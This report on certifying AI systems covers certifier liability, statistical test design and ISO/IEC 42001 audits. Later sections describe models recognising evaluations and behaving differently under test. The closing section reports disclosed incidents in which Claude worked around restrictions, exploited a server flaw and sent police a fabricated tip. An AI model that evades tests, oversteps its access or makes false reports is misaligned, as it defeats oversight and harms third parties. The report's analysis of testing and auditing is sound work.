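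A certifier that had to compensate victims would have a strong reason to be careful. Courts have sometimes allowed victims' claims against certifiers, but the rules differ by country and by the kind of loss.

The leading EU case came from the PIP scandal. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud by looking at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take every step needed to find out. The court also said notified bodies are there to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when a patient can claim damages.

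Schmitt lost in Germany later that year because the courts had found no warning signs that TÜV Rheinland should have acted on. In 2020, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in a case brought by a health insurer that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients if it neglects its duties. It sent that case back to a lower court to establish the facts.

French courts disagreed with one another. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015, but France's highest civil court overturned that judgment in 2018. In 2021, more than ten years after the fraud was discovered, the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

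English courts have treated claims for personal injury differently from claims for damaged property. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), a surveyor from a ship certification society had let a cracked ship continue its voyage after temporary repairs, and it sank. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the society owed the cargo's owners no duty of care. Most of the judges thought liability would upset the international rules on who bears losses at sea. But in *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal allowed an injured passenger to sue the inspector and the association that had approved a home-built aircraft.

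A California appeal court ruled in *Hanberry v Hearst* (1969) that a woman who slipped in new shoes could sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* magazine, which had put its seal of approval on them. The publisher had profited from encouraging people to trust the shoes, though it had neither made nor sold them.

Certifiers cannot easily claim the immunity of the government that appointed them. After a ferry sank in the Red Sea in 2006, killing more than 1,000 people, survivors and relatives sued its Italian certifiers, who claimed immunity because they had acted for Panama. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that the certifiers were not immune if they had not exercised public powers, and it regarded their checks as technical work.

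None of these cases concerned AI. The reasoning in *Schmitt* could apply to the AI Act, which also aims to protect the public, but a court would have to consider that the Act words its duties differently. Suppose a visitor breaks an arm after a false alert at the stadium. If the notified body had seen and ignored company records showing a much higher error rate than the company's application did, the visitor would have a reasonable argument for holding it liable. A visitor whom the steward only embarrassed in front of a crowd would have a weaker argument, because these judgments concern physical injuries and lost property.

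### Remedies and their costs

Each of the possible remedies has a cost, and some of them do little without another.

| Remedy | What it improves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator assigns the assessor | The company can no longer pick a lenient one | Needs several suitable bodies; assessors have less reason to be quick or cheap |
| All companies pay into a common fund | The assessor doesn't depend on one customer's fee | Somebody has to set fees for very different systems |
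| Rotation | No assessor stays long enough to become too friendly | The new assessor has to learn the system |
| Repeat tests | Careless or false results come to light | Pays for some work twice; only covers what others can repeat |
| Public assessors | No need to win customers | The state has to hire scarce specialists and may defend its own mistakes |
| Liability to third parties | Victims get compensation and careless certifiers pay | Slow lawsuits, higher fees and perhaps fewer assessors |

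Paying assessors from a common fund achieves little if companies can still choose their assessor. The stadium company would no longer pay its assessor directly, but the assessor would still earn more by attracting more companies, and leniency would still attract them. A regulator therefore also has to assign the assessors. Article 43 lets most providers choose their notified body, so the EU would have to change the law first. It would also need more assessors, because random assignment makes little difference when there are only two.

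Financial auditing already uses rotation, and EU law generally makes large listed companies change their audit firm after ten years. Ten years is far too long for AI, but with a much shorter period, assessors would often leave just as they began to understand a complicated system. Changing the individual assessor within the same body is less disruptive, although the body still wants to keep the customer.

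The Grenfell inquiry recommended that a new construction regulator should certify building products. The UK government rejected this role for the regulator in February 2025 because issuing certificates would give it a conflict of interest of its own. The concern is reasonable, since an authority that has certified a product has a motive not to find fault with it later. The AI Act nonetheless combines the two roles for face recognition used by the police, where the market surveillance authority also acts as the notified body.

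Repeat tests look like the best place to start with AI. Repeating a measurement at a factory means sending a team with equipment, but once an authority has a copy of the stadium software and a fresh set of photographs, it can run the test at little cost. The photographs must stay secret, or the company could train its software on them.

The authority would not have to repeat every test, but the fewer it repeats, the larger the penalty for a false report must be. Suppose a lenient report earns an assessor €50,000 in future business, and the authority rechecks one report in ten. If a recheck always exposes a false report, the expected penalty is a tenth of the actual one, so the penalty must exceed €500,000 to make leniency unprofitable. With one recheck in a hundred, it must exceed €5 million. Few courts would award that much for one stadium system, but losing its designation could easily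 cost an assessor more.

Repeat tests would have caught the false readings in Gujarat and probably the wrong gel at PIP. They would have done less about the pressure on Boeing's employees, and they cannot show whether a company handles complaints properly. To address those problems, an authority needs to protect people who report faults and read a random sample of assessors' files itself. It can do both without waiting for more notified bodies.

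## Testing the system: how much evidence a claim needs

A repeat test can expose a careless assessor only if both tests are large enough to tell a good system from a bad one. Suppose the stadium company tries its software on 1,000 visitors who are not on the list and gets no false alarms. A system that flags 0.2% of innocent visitors, twice the limit the company claims, would also give no false alarms in about 14% of such tests.

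### Planning the test

The tester should set the metric, the acceptance threshold and the rule for passing before anyone sees a result. Otherwise the company can choose a version of the claim that fits the results.

The next step is to define the population, meaning all the cases the claim covers. Nobody can write a formula for every face and every kind of weather at a stadium gate. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023) therefore suggests describing a procedure that draws one case at a time. The tester could randomly pick a match from next season's fixtures, a gate, and a minute between opening time and kick-off, then take the next visitor who walks through. The description has to be clear enough for engineers from outside the company to understand it the same way. "A representative set of visitors" is too vague, because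 two engineers could collect quite different crowds and both think they had followed it.

The tester then draws the sample, with each draw independent of the others. During the trial, the cameras can run as usual while the alerts go to the tester instead of the steward. The tester checks the identity of everyone the system flags, since an alert is a false alarm only if the person isn't on the list. Measuring misses requires a separate trial, because few banned people turn up and the tester would not recognise the ones the system let in. In that trial, volunteers can add their own photographs to the list and walk through the gates.

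The final report should give the number of visitors, the number of errors and the uncertainty. "No false alarms among 2,995 visitors, so the rate is below 0.1% at 95% confidence" is much more useful to a buyer than "100% accurate".

Test results are easier to trust when they come from a laboratory accredited to ISO/IEC 17025. The laboratory has to show that its method works, keep records detailed enough for somebody to repeat the test, and evaluate the uncertainty of its results. If it also states whether the system passed, it must explain how it took that uncertainty into account. However, accreditation does not correct for a bad sample. If the company supplies the photographs, the laboratory has to state that its results apply to the sample as received, and a certification body that reads this phrase should ask where the photographs came from.

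### How many visitors the claim needs

Let p be the probability that the system flags an innocent visitor. The chance that n independent visitors pass without a false alarm is (1 − p)^n. The tester wants a system at the limit of 0.1% to get through by luck at most 5% of the time, and so solves:

(1 − 0.001)^n = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

The system must therefore screen 2,995 innocent visitors without a false alarm. Because ln 0.05 is close to −3, dividing 3 by the limit gives almost the same answer, and a claim ten times as strict needs about ten times as many visitors. Testing the claim that the system catches at least 90% of banned visitors takes only 29 volunteers, with no misses.

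If the test allows no errors, good systems often fail too. A system with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only about a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 visitors without a false alarm. The tester can allow a few false alarms if the sample is larger. To find the sample size that allows three, the tester adds up the probabilities that a system at the limit produces zero, one, two or three false alarms, and chooses n so that the sum is 5%.

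| Test plan | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | If it is 0.05% | If it is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 visitors, no false alarms | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 7,750 visitors, up to 3 false alarms | 5% | 46% | 99% |
| 19,450 visitors, up to 12 false alarms | 5% | 82% | Over 99% |

All three plans protect visitors equally well from a system at the limit. The larger ones mainly reduce the company's risk of failing the test with a good product, so it is reasonable for the company to pay for the extra visitors.

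The company has to choose its plan in advance. If it starts with 2,995 visitors, gets a false alarm and then extends the test to 7,750 with three allowed, a system at the limit has two chances and passes about 8.5% of the time. Starting again with a new sample is worse, because after 14 attempts at the first plan, a system at the limit is more likely than not to have passed at least once. The certification body therefore needs to know about every attempt.

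A system that fails the test may still meet the limit. One false alarm among 2,995 visitors is an observed rate of 0.03%, but the true rate could be as high as about 0.16% at 95% confidence, so the result isn't enough to support the company's claim.

Making a separate claim for each group of people requires many more test visitors. To show that the rate is below 0.1% in each of eight groups, defined by sex and age, with no false alarms allowed, the company needs 8 × 2,995 = 23,960 visitors. Even a system with a true rate of 0.01% in every group would pass all eight tests only about 9% of the time. If the company tests 7,750 visitors per group and allows up to three false alarms in each, that system passes all eight tests 94% of the time, but the total rises to 62,000 visitors. A system with a true rate of 0.05% in every group would almost certainly fail at least one test under either plan.

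If the certificate requires all eight groups to pass, a system that breaks the limit for one group has at most a 5% chance of being certified. But if the company may advertise whichever groups passed, a system at the limit in every group has a 34% chance of passing in at least one by luck. Dividing the 5% by eight brings this risk back to about 5%, but raises the zero-failure sample to 5,073 visitors per group, or 40,584 in total.

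The tester also has to know which group each person belongs to. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the training and test data for an emotion recognition system contained too little information about race and age to compare groups, so the team had to adapt other datasets before it could assess fairness.

These sample sizes assume that each visitor is drawn independently and at random from the population in the claim, that the tester notices every false alarm, and that the system stays the same and behaves in the test as it will in use. Visitors do not have to be equally easy to tell apart from the people on the list, because a random sample will include easy and difficult faces in roughly the same proportions as the population.

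### Failures too rare to count

At 0.1%, a busy stadium can supply enough visitors in an evening. For much rarer failures, the same arithmetic gives impossible numbers.

A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure in 30 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, assuming that the chance of failure per input stays constant. With one copy running, the first failure would take more than a million years on average. With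 10,000 copies running at once, it would take 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

They found one exception, for systems that can be tested much faster than they are used. If a system receives one input a month in use, but a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the same test takes 16 days. Software that works on stored documents or photographs gets some of this benefit, because the tester doesn't have to wait for new inputs to arrive. Testing face recognition on a million faces still requires a million suitable photographs and the right answer for each.

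Finding and fixing faults does not solve the problem either, because later repairs improve the system less and less. Littlewood and Strigini describe how a military control system was tested while its engineers tried to repair each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total test time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, which leaves later repairs with less to improve. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the engineers need another long run without failures to gain confidence in the repair.

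Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that, for an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a t₀ / (t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without one. A thousand hours without failure therefore give only an even chance of another thousand. If we count visitors instead of hours, 2,995 visitors without a false alarm would give about a 7% chance of getting a crowd of 40,000 through without one. This doesn't contradict the company's claim, which allows up to 40 false alarms in such a crowd.

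An observer who already has good reason to trust the system can expect more. But for a thousand-hour test to support an even chance of a million hours without failure, the observer has to believe in the million hours almost fully before the test begins. A certificate covering very rare failures therefore rests mostly on evidence from outside the test, such as the system's design or experience with similar systems.

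*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the zero-failure rule to self-driving cars, using the death rate on American roads of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. If the cars' death rate equalled the human rate, estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the developer would have to observe about 96 deaths.

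Ten years later, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. This is close to 275 million, but the cars had crashes during those miles, and the software changed. Injuries are more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. According to Quartz (2026), Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers on the same routes, over more than 220 million miles. That is strong evidence for the cities where they drive, but weaker evidence for other places, because the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand. It also doesn't refute Kalra and Paddock, who asked whether a developer could prove safety by test driving before selling the cars.

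In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor accepts that the assumption of unchanging conditions is normally wrong. The contributor argues that the calculation is still useful, because a claim that lacks enough evidence even under ideal conditions is certainly too optimistic under real ones. But the contributor would rather calculate how much the miles driven add to the confidence engineers had before the first drive, since nobody would build such a car without many precautions.

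Another way to reduce the amount of testing is to learn from near misses as well as failures. The method in *Bounding the Black Box* makes many slightly altered copies of an input and records, for each copy, the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If those scores follow a normal curve, or can be mathematically transformed to follow one, the tester can use the curve to estimate how often the network would give a wrong answer, even if it gave none in the test. On small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, the estimates were within 1% of exact calculations and took under 16 minutes instead of hours.

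This saving depends on the curve, and according to the paper, the scores do not always follow it. For very rare failures, the tester also relies on the far end of the curve, where there are hardly any scores to check it against, so a curve that fits 1,000 scores well can still be badly wrong about a one-in-a-million failure.

### When the sample does not match the crowd

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives an example of two careful testers who disagree. An AI system recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. The other uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and gets 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. Either tester could have found this by weighting the separate results for cats and dogs by that ratio.

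At the stadium, an unrepresentative mix of test visitors could decide whether the company gets its certificate. Suppose the system flags 0.02% of innocent visitors in daylight and 0.3% after dark. If nine-tenths of the test visitors arrive in daylight, the average is about 0.05%, well within the limit. If half of the real visitors arrive after dark, the true rate is 0.16%. A tester working in August could make this mistake without noticing, and even a test that was representative of visitors in August may not be by December, when more of them arrive after dark.

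Weighting requires the tester to know how common each condition is. In Wiesbrock's method, the tester lists the conditions the system will meet, estimates how often each occurs, and describes how they depend on one another, for example that warm weather is more common in summer. Software then calculates probabilities for the combinations, and the tester draws cases according to those probabilities. Engineers often choose test cases to cover as many combinations as possible, however rare, which is a good way to find faults but cannot produce a failure rate. Wiesbrock reports that even a rough model of the frequencies gave better results in earlier experiments.

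A tester may deliberately include extra difficult cases, such as visitors in heavy rain, as long as the calculation corrects for it. Nessler and colleagues accept this but want a precise mathematical argument for each such departure from random sampling.

Correlated cases reduce the effective size of a sample. If the company uses ten photographs each of about 300 people, its 3,000 or so photographs amount to far fewer independent cases, because a person who resembles somebody on the list probably does so in most of their photographs. If the results for one person's photographs have a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 photographs count as roughly 545 independent cases. A perfect score on 545 cases supports an upper limit of about 0.55% on the error rate, more than five times the rate the company claims.

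The list of banned people causes a similar problem. A banned man who looks like many other people might cause repeated false alarms, so a test with one list of 500 people mainly shows how the system works with that list. A test on one night at a full stadium covers 40,000 visitors, but only one list and one evening's weather. The company would learn more by testing the same number of visitors across several stadiums, lists and months.

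Test cases must also be new to the system. Nessler and colleagues want the tester to draw them after training ends, and they count it as cheating if any information about them reaches the training process, even through the engineers' memories. They therefore reject fixed test sets for certification. Researchers can usefully compare training methods on a public set of photographs, but once a certificate depends on that set, nobody can rule out that companies have trained on it or adjusted their software to suit it.

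The drawback of fresh samples is that two laboratories will not get exactly the same result. If the true false-alarm rate is 0.05% and each laboratory tests 7,750 visitors, one might see two false alarms and pass the system, while the other sees six and fails it. A standard can make the sampling procedure repeatable, but it cannot remove this chance variation. Larger samples reduce the disagreement, and reporting the uncertainty in each result makes the disagreement easier to understand.

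### Answers that vary and graders that make mistakes

Unlike the stadium's face matcher, many language models give different answers to the same input. When Yorke ran the same set-up five times on the questions from Parliament, the topic assigned to 5.42% of the questions changed at least once. A system can therefore get a question right in the test and wrong the next day.

If users see only the first answer, the tester should count only one answer per question. Asking 300 questions ten times each produces 3,000 answers, but a tester who puts them into the zero-failure formula as 3,000 independent cases will claim far more than the test supports. Repeats still help measure how much the answers to a question vary. The sample should also include the different ways people word a request. *Bounding the Black Box* cites research in which small changes to a prompt's form made leading language models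 switch between refusing and answering harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time.

Testers often use another language model to mark the thousands of answers, and the calculation should account for its mistakes. If the grader misses 30% of failures, a test with no recorded failures in 2,995 answers supports an upper limit of only about 0.14% on the failure rate, and the tester needs 4,279 answers to support a limit of 0.1%. If the grader marks one good answer in a thousand as a failure, even a flawless system will fail the 2,995-answer zero-failure test 95% of the time.

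A grader may also make the same mistakes as the system it marks. In Yorke's experiment, all eight set-ups agreed with each other on how to label 191 questions but disagreed with the human coders. Some of these disagreements may be the coders' mistakes. But all eight set-ups used the same model, and a grader built on that model would probably have marked most of the 191 answers as correct. The tester should have people mark a random sample of the answers without seeing the grader's marks, and use the differences to estimate the grader's error rate.

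### Models that recognise a test

In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software designed to detect emissions tests and fully apply the pollution controls only during them. Some language models can now tell when they are being tested, although nobody programmed them to, perhaps because the task is unusually tidy or resembles a test they met in training. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quoted OpenAI's own report on its new model GPT-6.2 Astra, in which OpenAI said it had found more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated.

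If a model is more careful when it recognises a test, the measured failure rate will be too low. Suppose it recognises 80% of the test cases and makes no mistakes on them, but handles the rest as it would in normal use. The measured failure rate is then a fifth of the true rate, so a result that seems to support a limit of 0.1% supports only 0.5%. A larger sample would only measure the same misleading rate more precisely. Recognising a test may not change the model's answers, however, and it does not show that the model is trying to deceive anyone.

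The tester can make a test harder for the model to detect by drawing tasks from records of real use and removing obvious signs of a test, such as invented company names. The tester can also compare the results with what the model does in everyday work. These steps can't rule out detection, because a model may detect a test even when its output doesn't mention one. For a dangerous task, the tester may have no safe way to create realistic conditions. The stadium's face matcher is much easier to test because it receives only two photographs, although a dishonest company could still program it to behave differently in a laboratory.

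### Testing standards and certification by statistics

Standards bodies have begun to adapt their software testing rules to AI. ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an overview of testing AI systems, in November 2025. It applies the older ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series on software testing to AI systems and their components, and identifies suitable tests based on a system's risks. SGS, which sells certification and so has a reason to promote the standard, calls it the first milestone of a new series that will complement ISO/IEC 42001 (*Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series*, 2026).

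A standard of this kind can help the stadium company decide to test at dusk as well as in daylight, but the company still has to work out from the claim how many visitors to include. Face recognition also has an older standard, ISO/IEC 19795-1, on how to test biometric systems and report the results.

Nessler and colleagues propose making a statistical test the core of certification. This would require a definition of the application domain from which a tester can draw random cases, minimum performance requirements based on a risk analysis, and a test on independent samples. They made the proposal in 2023 in response to the draft AI Act, which they criticized for demanding extensive documentation without defining any testable level of quality. The final act requires thresholds but lets providers choose them. It still requires test data to be "sufficiently representative", a phrase Nessler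 and colleagues consider meaningless unless the data are a random sample from a well-defined population.

They are right that a certificate of accuracy has little value without such a test. They argue that only a test of the finished model can show whether it is fair, because balanced training data do not guarantee a fair system. But they go too far when they call rules about training data futile at best, because an assessor still needs the data to check for overlap with the test photographs.

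One of the three, Thomas Doms, works for the certification company TÜV Austria, which has worked with Johannes Kepler University Linz to develop its own catalogue of requirements for certifying machine learning. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) notes that only a summary is public, so other auditors cannot use the catalogue to certify a system. Buyers also cannot check exactly what a certificate based on it requires.

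The proposal works best for what Nessler and colleagues call locked systems, which do not change after the test. Any update can make a model better or worse, and only a new test can measure the effect. They think a few small, controlled updates might be acceptable before the next assessment, but the test result for a system that keeps learning by itself could be out of date within days.

Random sampling also misses people who are trying to defeat the system. A banned visitor who has worked out which hat and glasses fool the camera is not a random draw from the crowd. Nessler and colleagues think a tester can measure how well a chatbot answers typical first questions. But a user who keeps rephrasing a forbidden request is searching for the rare answer that a random sample would probably miss. The failure rate on typical questions does not predict how soon that user will succeed.

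## Auditing the organisation behind the system

Suppose two companies sell face matchers, and each flags 0.05% of innocent visitors in a well-run test. One company tests every update on fresh photographs before release, while the other installs updates as soon as its engineers finish them. Despite the identical test results, the second company's software may be much worse a year later.

Testing or inspecting the current version of an AI system shows little about how the company will handle new training data, complaints and failures. A management-system audit examines who is responsible for each and how the company has dealt with them so far.

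### How the audit works

The company first proposes a scope, meaning the sites, activities and AI systems the audit will cover. For example, ServiceNow, which sells workplace software, has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers only the management system supporting its ServiceNow AI products.

The company also writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it applies and gives reasons for leaving any out. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for the software company Automation Anywhere refers to version 1.2 of that company's statement. A careful buyer should ask for the statement too, because two companies with similar certificates may have chosen different controls.

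The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the company's policies, risk assessments and internal audit reports to see whether it is ready for stage 2, the full audit. If the stadium company has no written procedure for complaints, it can write one before stage 2.

In stage 2, which usually takes place at the company's offices, the auditors check whether staff follow the procedures. They read records, watch people work and interview them. An auditor might ask an engineer how she would release an urgent fix two hours before kick-off, and then look up what happened the last time somebody had to do so.

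Auditors can't read everything, so they take samples, which they should choose themselves rather than leave to the company. Suppose the company released 200 updates last year and skipped the required test for 20 of them. An auditor who reads ten release records chosen at random has about a 66% chance of finding at least one of the 20, and reading 25 records raises this to 94%. If the company skipped only four tests, reading ten records gives a 19% chance, so the auditor should also add some records that look risky, such as those for updates released on the day of a match.

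When the company fails to meet a requirement, the auditors record a nonconformity. It is major if it casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. One missing signature would probably be minor, while five untested updates in a row would be major.

The company has to correct the fault and deal with its cause. It could test the five updates now, then change its release software to block any version without a test report. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the certification body must verify that the company has dealt with a major nonconformity before it certifies, but it can accept a plan to fix a minor one. If it can't verify the major fix within six months after stage 2, it has to repeat that stage.

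Someone who did not take part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate. The auditors return at least once a year and carry out a fuller audit in the third year, before the certificate expires. If a company drops a procedure just after a visit, most of a year could therefore pass before an outsider notices.

### From policy to record to system

Suppose the stadium company's policy forbids staff from installing a new version until an independent tester has shown that it flags fewer than 0.1% of innocent visitors. The auditor picks version 3.2 from the list of releases and asks for the test report. The report shows two false alarms among 7,750 visitors, and the tester signed it before the release.

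The auditor next compares the settings in the report with those at one of the stadiums, rather than concluding at this point that the company follows its policy. The stadium uses a lower match threshold. The change log shows that a support engineer lowered it after the operator complained that a banned man had got in. Nobody repeated the test, because the policy covers new versions and the company did not count a new threshold as one.

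The company's documents were all in order, but nobody had tested the system running at the gates. The company should restore the old threshold or test the new one, and then extend its policy to cover changes in settings.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets extra rules for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. NABCB, India's accreditation body for certifiers, reproduces them in a checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

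Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of experience related to AI systems, and 24 hours of relevant training. Auditors must also have worked on other management-system audits. The team must understand topics such as bias, data quality, software development and the AI technology within the scope. It must also be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the part of the management system that failed. At the stadium, the team might trace a wrongly stopped visitor's complaint back to the untested threshold.

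One year of AI experience is a low requirement for an auditor. An auditor with that much experience may be able to check whether a company reviews its training data, but probably can't judge whether the review was any good. The rules for the whole audit team partly make up for this. A technical expert can also help, but may not act as an auditor.

Before the audit, the certification body must ask whether the company will withhold any relevant information, such as source code or raw data, because it is confidential. If the auditors can't do their work without it, the audit must wait until the company grants suitable access. This gives the auditors a good reason to refuse an audit limited to policies and presentations. However, the certification body decides what information it needs, and it may be reluctant to press the company for more because the company is its customer.

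Under NABCB's checklist, a certification body also may not advise its certification clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It may not outsource the audits, although it can hire individual auditors. Its certificates must identify the version of the statement of applicability and state that they do not authorise the company to label its products.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286

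ISO/IEC 42001 is meant for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. It requires the organisation to set an AI policy and objectives, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, monitor its work and correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data, testing and suppliers, and the organisation selects the ones it needs.

EN 18286 has the narrower purpose of helping providers meet Article 17 of the AI Act, which lists what a quality management system for high-risk AI must contain. This includes a strategy for complying with the law, procedures for design and testing, data management, monitoring after sale, and reporting of serious incidents to the authorities.

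| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended for | Any organisation that works with AI | Providers that have to meet the AI Act |
| Main purpose | Managing AI responsibly and in line with the organisation's objectives | Meeting Article 17 |
| Risks | Whatever could affect the organisation's objectives, as well as effects on people and society | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights |
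| Choice of requirements | The organisation can leave out controls if it gives reasons | The law sets the list, but small providers can meet it in simpler ways |
| Effect under the AI Act | None | Presumption of conformity for the quality management system |

The two standards overlap a good deal, so the stadium company could use the same test reports and complaint records for both. ISO/IEC 42006 lets auditors accept combined documentation if they can still identify the AI management system in it.

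ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act define risk differently, which was one of the European Commission's reasons for not accepting the standard as a way to meet Article 17. ISO standards for management systems define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives, so losing a large customer is a risk. The AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. ISO/IEC 42001 does require a company to consider the visitors whom stewards wrongly stop, but the company sets its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable.

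Like EN 18286, ISO/IEC 42001 leaves out the act's requirements for the AI system itself, such as accuracy. The auditors check whether the company's management system can keep it within the law. They don't decide whether the company obeys the law, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 states in a note that the audit is "not a legal compliance audit".

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is still useful to a company preparing for the AI Act, because the company will already have many of the records it needs.

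### Whether certificates change conduct

If careful companies are more likely to apply for certificates, a simple comparison with uncertified companies makes certification look more effective than it is. Suppose certified companies have four serious incidents a year and uncertified companies have ten. If the certified companies had only five a year before they applied, certification may account for just one of the six incidents that separate the two groups.

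Nobody seems to have separated the effect of certification to ISO/IEC 42001, which dates only from December 2023, from this selection. There is much more research on ISO 9001, for quality management, and ISO 14001, for environmental management.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied nearly 1,000 companies in California and compared those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not. The adopters were far more likely to survive, and the survivors' sales, employment and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Matching similar companies makes the comparison fairer but can't remove unmeasured differences. For example, an ambitious new manager might apply for a certificate and also find new customers.

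Some of the growth may also have come from the certificate's effect on buyers, which can bring in business even if the product is no better. Terlaak and King (2006) followed American manufacturing facilities over 11 years and found that they grew faster after ISO 9000 certification, but that operational improvements did not explain the faster growth. The effect was larger where buyers had more trouble finding out about suppliers.

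Researchers disagree about whether ISO 14001 attracts facilities with better environmental performance. *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions* (King, Lenox and Terlaak, 2005) used data on thousands of American manufacturing facilities. Facilities were more likely to certify when their customers were distant or foreign and so could not easily check on them, but certification was not a sign of better environmental performance. Toffel (2006), also using data on thousands of American facilities, found that the standard did attract cleaner ones, and that they improved further after adopting it.

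Potoski and Prakash (2005) found a similar improvement in a study of more than 3,000 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the researchers adjusted for past emissions, past compliance with the law and differences in how likely facilities were to seek certification. This is the best evidence here that certification itself changes conduct, but it depends on the statistical correction for those differences and on self-reported emissions figures.

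Outside audits may be part of the reason. King and Lenox (2000) studied Responsible Care, an American chemical industry programme that did not then require outside audits, and found that its members improved more slowly than other chemical companies. The two programmes differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Certified organisations also vary widely around the average. Aravind and Christmann (2011) found that facilities that implemented ISO 14001 thoroughly had better environmental performance after certification than those that implemented it poorly. Boiral (2007) studied nine certified organisations in Canada and found that some treated the standard largely as a ceremony, with paperwork that had little to do with daily work.

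Certification therefore probably improves some companies, mostly those that use the management system between audits. It is harder to say how far this applies to AI companies. A factory can measure its emissions, but an AI company may not know how many people its system has wrongly rejected or stopped. This makes it harder for the company to improve and for researchers to tell whether it has.

### Anthropic's certificate and the false police tip

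Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has both an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a detailed public record of things that went wrong. In January 2025, it announced that Schellman, an accredited certification body, had certified its AI management system (Anthropic, 2025). According to the announcement, the system's key elements include testing and monitoring to verify that AI systems behave as intended. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) also includes the certification.

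Neither the announcement nor the registry entry gives the certificate's scope. Anthropic lists the certificate in a support article about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the interface through which other companies use its models. This suggests that the certificate covers the management of those products. It is unclear whether it also covers the company's internal evaluations, so a buyer would have to check the certificate and the statement of applicability.

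Those evaluations matter because of incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October 2026 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During evaluations and internal use, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

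Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the tip through a form on a police website about unsolved murders. The model had been told to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The model wrote that it had seen somebody matching the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

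The model sent the tip on 18 July. The police learned of it only when the company told them on 7 October, 81 days later (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The police found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

A company can meet ISO/IEC 42001 and still have failures, because the standard mainly requires it to look for risks, monitor its systems and correct what goes wrong. The incident therefore doesn't show that Schellman was wrong to issue the certificate. If internal evaluations are within the scope, the auditors can ask at their next visit who approved a test on live websites, whether anyone considered the people who run those sites, and who was supposed to read the logs. An earlier audit might have found the gap in the instructions, but only if the auditors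 had picked this evaluation to review and thought about what the list of forbidden actions left out.

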